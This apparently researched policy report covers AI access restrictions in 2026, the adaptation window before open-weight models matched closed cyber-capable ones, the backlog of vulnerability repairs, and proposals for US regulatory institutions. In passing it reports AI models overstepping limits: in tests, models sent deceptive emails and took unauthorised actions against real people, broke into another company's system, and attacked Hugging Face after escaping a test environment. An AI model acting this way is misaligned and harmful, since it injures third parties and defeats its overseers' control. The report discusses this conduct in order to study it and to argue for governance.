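3. Ask Anthropic to block anything resembling the bypass in the meantime, and leave the rest of Fable 5 running.
4. Keep Mythos 5 available to vetted partners, but suspend any partner suspected of giving access to China.
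5. Tell the company in writing what would lead to a full shutdown, what would end the restrictions, who would decide and by when.

If the second step had shown that Fable 5 was far more helpful to attackers than other public models, officials would have had good grounds to shut it down that night. A short shutdown while the tests ran would also have been defensible, because the possible harm was serious and Anthropic could easily turn the model back on. Keeping it off for eighteen days was much harder to justify once it was clear that weaker models could do the same thing.

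Anthropic could have prepared better too. It had promised customers a product it might have to withdraw at short notice, but when the order came it could not separate users by country or risk. It could also have agreed with the government beforehand to pause a model for a day or two on request, provided officials shared their evidence during the pause. Instead, the two sides spent the afternoon of 12 June arguing over whether to pause.

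## Using the period of restricted access to build defences

One reason US officials gave for shutting off Anthropic's models in June was that national security agencies needed a few weeks to strengthen their own defences. If a capability is going to spread anyway, restricting it only delays its spread, and the delay is useful only if defenders use it to prepare.

The adaptation buffer begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability and ends when the capability is widely available. Toner suggests lengthening it at both ends. Developers can delay the release of open-weight models with the same capability, and they can forecast sooner by running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task such as making a biological weapon. But a buffer can end early, for instance if somebody finds a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking.

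### How long the buffer lasted after Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, its researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) without human help.

Other closed models soon caught up. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made one of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had measured when it was tested that April. By the summer, four closed models that the public could use had completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, TechInformed reports. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The developers of those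 models could still filter requests and close accounts, so the buffer lasted until people could download an equivalent model.

| Open-weight model | Weights published (2026) | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | Matched closed models from February on short tasks; reached step 11 of 32 in the network attack, on average |
| Kimi K3 | Planned for the end of July | Reached step 17, against 28.5 for the leading American models |
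| GLM-5.3 | Around the end of August | Built exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | Completed 3 of 10 attacks on a better-defended network, against 2 of 10 for Mythos 5 |

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that model level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, in cyber abilities. AISI warned in July that open-weight models' lag of four to seven months did not show whether they would repeat the big jumps of April.

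*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. Z.ai then published the weights, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared. The difference between the two models' exploit figures, which Blanco takes from Anthropic's tests, is small enough that it could be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison, but it had no obvious reason to make its own model look easy to match.

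Open-weight models took longer to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which came out in June. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 and that the model refused nothing.

The buffer after Mythos Preview therefore lasted about five to eight months, depending on the test. The upper figure is less certain because it comes from ten attempts per model on one of the networks, and from a comparison with a newer model than Mythos Preview, so an open-weight model may have caught up with Mythos Preview sooner. If the abilities of OpenAI's Astra, released in September, spread at the same pace, people will be able to download an equivalent between February and May 2027.

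Defenders could have started work before April. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the best score on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. But at the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model still scored zero on the long attack scenarios in Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. A careful official could have forecast that AI would soon find many more flaws, but not that it would exploit them within months.

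By 6 October, after the buffer had ended, nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, according to the analyst Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of a known attack is mildly reassuring, but the weights had been public for little more than a month, and victims often cannot tell which tools an intruder used.

### What defenders did with the time

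The large companies in Project Glasswing made good use of their early access. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In May, Anthropic reported that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual.

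Progress was much slower in open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, many without outside review | 5,087 |
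| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 |
| Repaired in a published update | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's count of 629 fixes is higher because it includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report, while VulnCheck relied on the status shown in the ledger. The larger number is the better measure of repairs. KIberblick adds that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft repair in their own products.

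Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the reported flaws. Garrity (2026) noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard showed 421 repairs in early September. Maintainers therefore completed about 208 more in two months. At that rate, repairing the remaining 4,458 would take over three years. The true backlog is smaller, because some reports are mistaken or trivial, but it will still outlast a buffer of five to eight months.

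Glasswing's results are also small compared with the total number of software flaws published for 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that, by 9 November, organisations had published 93,450 entries for the year in CVE, the main public catalogue of such flaws. VulnCheck could credit 442 of them, or about 0.5%, to Anthropic. Epoch AI studied 21 large organisations, including Microsoft and Google, and found a spike in recorded flaws in 2026. It attributes at least some of the spike to flaws becoming easier to find.

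Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck treats this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project. Attackers have also had little time to exploit the most recent discoveries.

### The federal clearinghouse

President Trump's executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse to coordinate software testing and the work of finding, fixing and disclosing flaws. The order also told CISA to help state and local governments and infrastructure operators get AI tools for defence, and gave the federal personnel office 60 days to expand hiring of security specialists (Austin and Barsky, 2026, *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal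 Oversight*).

A clearinghouse could prevent a lot of wasted work. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 to 1,670 between September and November, and that maintainers had already repaired 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. If every developer sends its own list, a volunteer may have to read about the same bug several times. A shared, confidential list would show who has already reported each bug and whether someone is working on a fix.

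Companies take part in the clearinghouse voluntarily, so it cannot make anyone repair anything. The order also came late, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. On the shortest estimate, more than a third of the buffer had already passed by then. A government that expects another such jump should set up the office and hire its staff in advance.

### Why fixing takes longer than finding

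A model can search code day and night, but people still have to check what it finds. By October, Anthropic's scans had produced more than 29,000 possible flaws, and people had reviewed only about 6,000. The model also tends to overrate severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way, according to Garrity.

Some of this checking now falls on the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, 6 were minor and 9 still awaited a decision. Anthropic's 94.2% accuracy figure covers only findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts as correct both duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix, so it is a poor measure of how useful the average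 report is to the maintainer who receives it.

Anthropic said in May that open-source maintainers needed two weeks on average to patch a serious bug, and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies can move faster with their own code. In three weeks, users of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with a model that was already on general sale. This suggests that a shortage of people to make repairs limits open-source security more than lack of access to the best model does.

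Then users have to install the patch. A hospital needs to test it first, because an update that crashes the patient records system can do as much damage as an intruder. Some medical scanners and factory controllers run software whose maker no longer issues updates, and others can be updated only during a planned shutdown. Moody's found that flaws attackers have exploited typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October.

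That delay has become much more dangerous. A patch shows which part of a program was faulty. Silvanovich (2026), of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that AI can now use that information to work out almost immediately how to attack the old version. Publishing a fix therefore protects people who install it at once but increases the danger for everyone else.

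Researchers who find a flaw in software usually give its maker a deadline, then publish the flaw even if there is no fix. Google's Project Zero will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Arghire's *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces deadlines of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for some flaws in critical infrastructure or technical standards, according to IT之家's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026).

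Shorter deadlines make sense for a large company that has been slow to act, especially since an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaw. They are riskier for a volunteer with dozens of unread reports, because if the volunteer misses the deadline, publication shows attackers which flaws they can still exploit. An AI developer that sends thousands of reports should therefore help with the repairs before it enforces a shorter deadline.

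### Does a buffer of months help in biology?

Biological defences take much longer to build. Companies produced the first Covid-19 vaccines in a record time of less than a year, but they relied on many years of earlier research. A vaccine maker also has to run trials, manufacture the doses and get them to billions of people, and the vaccine may give no protection against a different virus.

Toner's suggestions for biology include:

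- screening orders for DNA and other key materials
- developing treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine
- building factories that can quickly increase production
- stockpiling protective equipment
- expanding systems that detect outbreaks

A government could do some of this within months. It could require DNA companies to screen orders, and it could buy masks from existing factories if it did so before an outbreak, when everyone else would turn to the same suppliers. It could also pay for more sewage testing, which can reveal an outbreak before many people see a doctor. New vaccines and factories take years. Suppose a factory takes three years to build and open-weight models follow the first dangerous closed model by six months. For the factory to be ready when the open-weight models arrive, construction would have to start two and a half years before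 the closed model was trained.

Forecasts therefore matter more in biology than in computer security. In 2025, Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, partly because OpenAI had said its models were nearly able to do so. Governments that accepted this forecast have had well over a year to prepare.

AISI's estimates cover only cyber abilities, so biological abilities may not take the same five to eight months to spread. If they do, a restriction of that length would help with screening and stockpiles but would end well before new vaccines were ready. This is a strong reason for developers to keep the weights of models with dangerous biological abilities private for much longer.

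### What to have running before access widens

A government or developer is unlikely to complete every item below in time. If an open-weight model with the same cyber abilities appears first, limits on hosted models will mostly hold back defenders, so access should widen anyway. For biology, it is worth waiting longer as long as nobody has published an equivalent. Before widening access, the people responsible should have money and staff in place for these jobs:

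1. Confirm each flaw that AI finds, and remove duplicates, before asking a volunteer to read the report.
2. Pay maintainers of the most widely used open-source projects, and send them a tested draft repair with each serious report.
3. Help hospitals, utilities and local governments test and install urgent patches within days.
4. List equipment that nobody can patch, disconnect it from the internet where possible, and budget for replacing it.
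5. Rehearse running essential services without their computers, and restoring those computers from clean backups.
6. Test each major open-weight model as soon as it appears, and tell defenders how much time they probably have left.
7. Publish the number of serious flaws still unrepaired and the typical time from report to installed patch.
8. For biological capabilities, have DNA screening and outbreak detection working, protective equipment in storage, and contracts signed for emergency production of vaccines and treatments.

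## The institutions a managed-access regime needs

Somebody has to decide when defences are strong enough to widen access. In June 2026 US officials made such decisions through phone calls and hurried letters. A lasting regime needs people to do at least seven jobs: set the danger threshold, test models, admit users, receive incident reports, order a model's withdrawal, hear appeals and pay for it all. Aviation, medicines and nuclear power have had bodies for most of these jobs for decades, and in each field those bodies have failed in ways that AI regulators could repeat.

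| Job | Who does it for AI in the US, late 2026 | What is missing | Nearest precedent | Its known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the danger threshold | The NSA's director, for cyber capabilities | A public definition, and an equivalent for biology | Nuclear licensing, where the law lists what needs a licence | Rules written for one type of reactor fit new designs badly |
| Test models | Developers, federal testers and the UK's AI Security Institute | Permanent staff and published methods | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft | It relied on Boeing's own employees for much of the checking of the 737 MAX |
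| Admit users | Developers, with officials approving some early partners | Published criteria, deadlines and reasons | Licences for radioactive materials | In 2007 government investigators got one within a month for a fake company |
| Receive incident reports | California, under a state law, and federal officials when companies volunteer | A federal duty to report, and investigators | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes | It can only recommend changes |
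| Order withdrawal | The Commerce Department, through export rules | A power designed for the purpose, with limits | The FAA, which can ground aircraft | It grounded the 737 MAX only after dozens of other countries had |
| Hear appeals | Ordinary courts | A hearing within days | Nuclear licensing boards | Some hearings have taken years |
| Pay | Developers and taxpayers | A stable budget | Drug companies' fees, which fund much of the FDA's reviewing | The reviewers depend on the industry they judge |

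AI regulators will find it especially hard to test without relying on the companies they regulate. The FAA let Boeing's employees check so much of the 737 MAX partly because Boeing had the engineers who understood it. Two crashes of the plane, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Government testers of AI need a developer's help to get access to a model and often to understand it. They can accept that help if they choose the tests themselves and decide what the results mean.

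Testers also need secure computers. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access for a test and turned off some of their safeguards. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as sending deceptive emails, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The testing company Irregular accidentally left a Meta model with internet access, and the model broke into another company's system.

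In aviation, two offices handle incidents. One collects confidential reports, and people who promptly report a near miss usually avoid punishment. The other, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes and can demand evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 post from the Canary Institute, describes an American attempt to copy the NTSB for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 under an executive order, investigated a major break-in at Microsoft and identified its causes, but it could not demand evidence. In January 2025 the government dissolved it by memo while it was investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks. The NTSB has lasted about sixty years, largely because Congress wrote its duties into law.

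### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump almost signed a stricter order in May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that he cancelled the ceremony after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to other trusted partners. The signed version cut this to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Before May, some officials had spoken of an "FDA for AI", but both versions ruled out mandatory licensing.

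The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of cyber capabilities and a voluntary review process. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers who take part can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Because the partners get the model first, the public may have to wait more than 30 days.

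Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, since developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. Secrecy about the standard a model has to meet is much harder to justify. If the standard is secret, developers cannot plan for it and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat rival companies alike.

### The August framework

Officials finished the review process on time and presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that they had decided to share the details only with participants. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

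Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios. The framework applies to closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. Various officials carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge. During those 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit employees' access.

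If the limit on employees covers the developer's own staff, as Nolan thinks it does, it is one of the framework's better ideas. Companies often use a new model internally for weeks before releasing it, and most earlier proposals ignored this. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so a company may already have used its model widely by the time it submits it.

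The framework excludes open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them after release. A voluntary American process could not bind Chinese developers, but it could have covered American open-weight models. Review before release matters more for these models than for hosted ones, because nobody can reverse their release. Some open-weight developers dislike the exemption, because customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

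### Who counts as a trusted partner

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own early partners until the summer. In July, CNBC reported that the government was now deciding which organisations got access, through a programme called Gold Eagle. The White House replied that participation was voluntary (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after in corporate America, but companies did not know how to join. Officials had not said whether foreign governments could qualify.

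A place on the list has commercial value as well as security value. A bank that gets a stronger model a month before its competitors can repair its software sooner, and it may also build better products sooner. Officials who control the list can therefore reward friends and punish enemies without leaving a written record.

### Is this licensing?

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the government now controls what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It says these controls together amount to licensing, though no single one does. Its main evidence is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6, two weeks after the export order against Anthropic. The think tank accepts that the export order may have been legitimate, but worries that a president could use the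 same power to, for example, give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election.

Critics on the right also call the framework licensing. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute describes it as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The administration says that nobody needs its permission, and the order supports this. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale concludes that developers keep control of release dates, but expects the voluntary terms to spread into government contracts. A developer that refuses a review still risks an export order like the one in June, so for the few companies with the strongest closed models, the voluntary review probably works much like a licence. The clearest evidence against this would be a leading developer skipping the review and releasing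 its model without consequences.

A real licence would in some ways treat developers better. Licensing laws normally give applicants published criteria, a decision with reasons and a right to challenge it in court. The June order says it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The Institute for Law & AI considers it a serious problem that officials rely on powers never designed for AI and give the affected company no due process. It wants Congress to pass a law as soon as possible.

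### The independence of the testing centre

The government's main civilian testers work at CAISI, which the Commerce Department has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In about April 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. By October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI staff to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official pointed to coordination problems.

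On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the US centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried the story under a headline about concerns over independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) adds that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

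None of this shows that the White House has changed a test result. Closer ties could even help, since the testers need intelligence about attackers and quick decisions from several agencies. But the White House also promotes American AI, so the people judging whether a model is safe may want it to succeed. The US Atomic Energy Commission promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because few people trusted it to do both.

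The end of publication may be a bigger loss than the change of managers. The UK's AI Security Institute is also part of a government department, but it publishes enough of its methods and results for outsiders to find mistakes. If CAISSI publishes nothing, outsiders can't check whether its findings are honest or were shaped to suit someone.

### Three ways to run the regime

| | Developers decide | The executive decides | An agency set up by law decides |
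|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | They know their own models best | Good intelligence about attackers, few AI specialists | Has to hire specialists or borrow them |
| Speed | Hours | Hours to weeks | Days for an emergency order, months or years for a rule |
| Secrecy | They publish what they choose | Officials can classify tests and criteria | The law can require published rules and reasons |
| Capture | The company judges its own product | Companies with access to the president get a hearing | Staff may come from the industry and return to it |
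| Abuse of power | Can shut out competitors | Can punish critics and reward allies | Fixed grounds and courts limit it, but do not prevent it |

Developers are best placed to vet and monitor users because they hold the accounts and can see the requests. But they are a poor choice to decide how much danger the public should accept, since every month of delay reduces their revenue. They may also sell products that compete with those of the security companies applying for access.

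The executive can act quickly, as it did in June when it got two models withdrawn worldwide in an evening. It can also act on secret intelligence, which may be the only warning of an attack. But in June it published no evidence and held no hearing. Distrust made this worse. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so many people doubted that the June order was only about security, whatever officials' real reasons were.

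A statutory agency has to consult the public before it changes a binding rule. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, argues that this helps prevent capture, because a regulator that can revise its standards at will is always open to influence from the company that knows most. But consultation is slow, and the adaptation buffer after Mythos Preview lasted only five to eight months, so a rule about one model could arrive after people could already download an equivalent. An agency therefore needs to write general rules in advance and use temporary orders for particular models.

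American agencies have also become less independent of the president. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the protections that stopped presidents from dismissing agency officials at will. A new AI agency would need other defences, such as duties written into law, a budget that officials can't easily withhold, published results and review by judges.

Developers should vet users under published criteria, and an agency should set those criteria and test models. The executive should be able to suspend a model for a few weeks in an emergency, but should have to persuade a court to extend the suspension.

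### The main proposals

Five plans got most of the attention in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* appeared on the same day as the executive order, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* followed eight days later. Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act in July, and Amodei published a new plan in November.

| Plan | Models covered | Who tests | Can the government stop a model? |
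|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | "The most capable", with no figure | CAISSI, plus certified private assessors | No |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10²⁵ training operations, if the company has over $500 million in AI revenue or spends over $1 billion on AI research | Qualified outside evaluators | Yes, for four kinds of catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties for bigger companies | Licensed private verifiers, for the biggest companies | Yes, for 45 days at first |
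| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, if they earn the company at least $500 million a year | Not covered | Yes, after a serious incident |
| Amodei's November plan | Frontier developers' models | Outside testers, with evaluators inside the companies | Yes, including risky training |

In its blueprint, OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISSI permanent, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to secure computers for classified work. Once the centre is ready, developers would have to submit their strongest models for testing before public release. The centre could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish its response to the findings. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

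Khan points out that such a requirement is limited by the centre's capacity to run tests. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and each test takes 30 days. The centre would be running between two and three tests at a time on average, and more when several companies launched at once. A tiny office would often miss its deadlines. Developers would have a reason to lobby against a bigger budget, since they could skip the test if the centre was overworked. Congress could reduce this incentive by giving the centre one short extension.

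Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* takes the FAA as a model and proposes that the government be able to block or reverse a release. This power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. The proposal also calls for protection against political favouritism. Two days after Anthropic published it, the Commerce Department shut off the company's models using a power that had no such protection.

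Amodei had less praise for medicines regulators, complaining in the same essay that drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European approval systems. Even a process a tenth as long would take longer than rivals need to match many AI capabilities.

In November, Amodei went further and asked for the government to have the power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside the company, and Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture".

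Sacks has a point, because a pause tends to preserve the existing ranking of companies, and Anthropic is near the top. Strict tests are also easier for a rich company to afford than for a start-up. But the plan would slow Anthropic too, and its June thresholds would spare small companies. Anthropic's interest is a good reason to let other people write the details, but it has little bearing on whether outside testing is needed.

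**The FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced this bill on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duty:

- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report on its risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
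- Companies with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit.
- Companies with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed private verifier to assess them continuously.

A new official in the Commerce Department would write the rules and license the verifiers. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model. The first order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, with renewal only on new findings. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

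The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Misuse counts only if the model helps with a weapon and that help is not otherwise publicly available. Officials would have struggled to show this about the June bypass, since weaker public models could find the same flaws. The bill makes its process the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could still try to justify an export order on another ground, such as foreign spying, so Congress would need tighter wording to prevent a repeat of June.

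*Congress moves at tech pace* praises the bill but finds several gaps. The bill provides no money. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the new official, who would have no fixed term and no power to demand documents after an incident. Only the biggest companies, roughly five, would have verifiers with a duty to raise the alarm. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that employees would have no protected way to report violations and that the bill would override state safeguards. If a court struck down the federal duties but left that override in place, developers might face neither federal nor state rules.

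Another weakness is that officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 10²⁵ in a year, and its developer would have no obligations to the government. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover such a model, but only for about another year. A regime aimed at dangerous capabilities should therefore also cover any model that passes a capability test, however little computing was used to train it.

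**Government or private testers.** Khan suggests that a government team could be faster and more independent while there are only about five leading developers. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a commentary on an earlier draft of the bill, argues for licensed private verifiers instead because good tests do not exist yet. Competing firms might well invent better tests. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, they can shop for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill's main safeguard is a yearly report to Congress on the verifiers' independence. Letting the regulator assign verifiers would be a stronger safeguard.

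The libertarian Cato Institute favors relying as far as possible on voluntary standards and on courts applying existing law. This approach suits harms that money can repair, such as those from a faulty product, much better than it suits the release of a pathogen, which nobody can recall.

**The AI Kill Switch Act.** Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during internal testing, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large companies that host models to be able to cut off a user or shut down the whole system. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a serious incident. Supporters argue that reliable ways to stop AI would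 let companies use it in more demanding work, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*.

The bill provides substantial investigative powers, including subpoenas, and fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order. Its appeal rights are weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force, and the request would count as denied if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also appeal directly to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill does not give it a quick hearing at which the department would have to justify the order.

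The definition of an incident also excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so it might exclude the Hugging Face attack. A lawyer could argue, though, that the test ended once the models escaped their controlled environment. The text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI's confirmation, which may explain the gap.

Neither bill had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* shows that bill still in House committees. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, as Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

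### What EU law already requires

The EU's AI Act, which took effect in stages after its adoption in 2024, already gives a public body several of these jobs. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can add models below that line. The developer of such a model must:

- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold
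- test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce the risks it finds
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the computers that hold it

Developers do not need approval before releasing a model. Under the original timetable, the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts. Unlike the White House's framework, these duties also cover open-weight models with systemic risk.

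European law is therefore ahead on thresholds, incident reports, withdrawal and appeals, but it does not determine which customers should get a dangerous capability. And because the Commission is a political body that also negotiates trade with the United States, it may hesitate to withdraw an American model.

### What to build, and in what order

A minimum regime needs four public bodies: a permanent testing centre, a regulator that sets thresholds and can suspend a model, an incident board with its own investigators, and an appeals panel that can rule within days. Developers can continue to decide which users to admit, provided that refused applicants can appeal to the panel. One department could house the testers and the regulator, but it should not also promote AI sales.

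The order matters because some parts are quick to create and others take years. Khan warns that if Congress overrides state laws first, the states' rules could disappear before the federal replacements work. A safer order for the United States would be:

1. Publish the August framework, including the criteria for covered models and trusted partners. The White House could do this immediately and still keep the test questions secret.
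2. Require developers to report serious incidents within days, and protect employees who report them. Set up the incident board at the same time, with the power to demand evidence.
3. Replace the use of export rules with an emergency power that has fixed grounds, expires within weeks and gives the developer a prompt hearing.
4. Give the testing centre a permanent budget and a duty to publish its results. Developers could pay for it through a fee set by Congress, so that no company can cut its payment after a bad result.
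5. Make testing before release compulsory once the centre can meet its deadlines.
6. License private testers to handle extra work, and let the regulator assign them.
7. Override state laws only where a federal equivalent is already working.

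## Trading access for safeguards between countries

US regulators have no right to inspect a laboratory in another country, but the US government can offer that country something it wants in return for letting inspectors in. In the 1950s, the US shared nuclear technology with other countries on these terms, after several years of trying to keep the technology to itself.

### From secrecy to Atoms for Peace

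The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the federal government control of American nuclear materials and reactors. It also made revealing nuclear secrets a crime, with death as the maximum penalty. The act ended cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs.

In the same year, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance.

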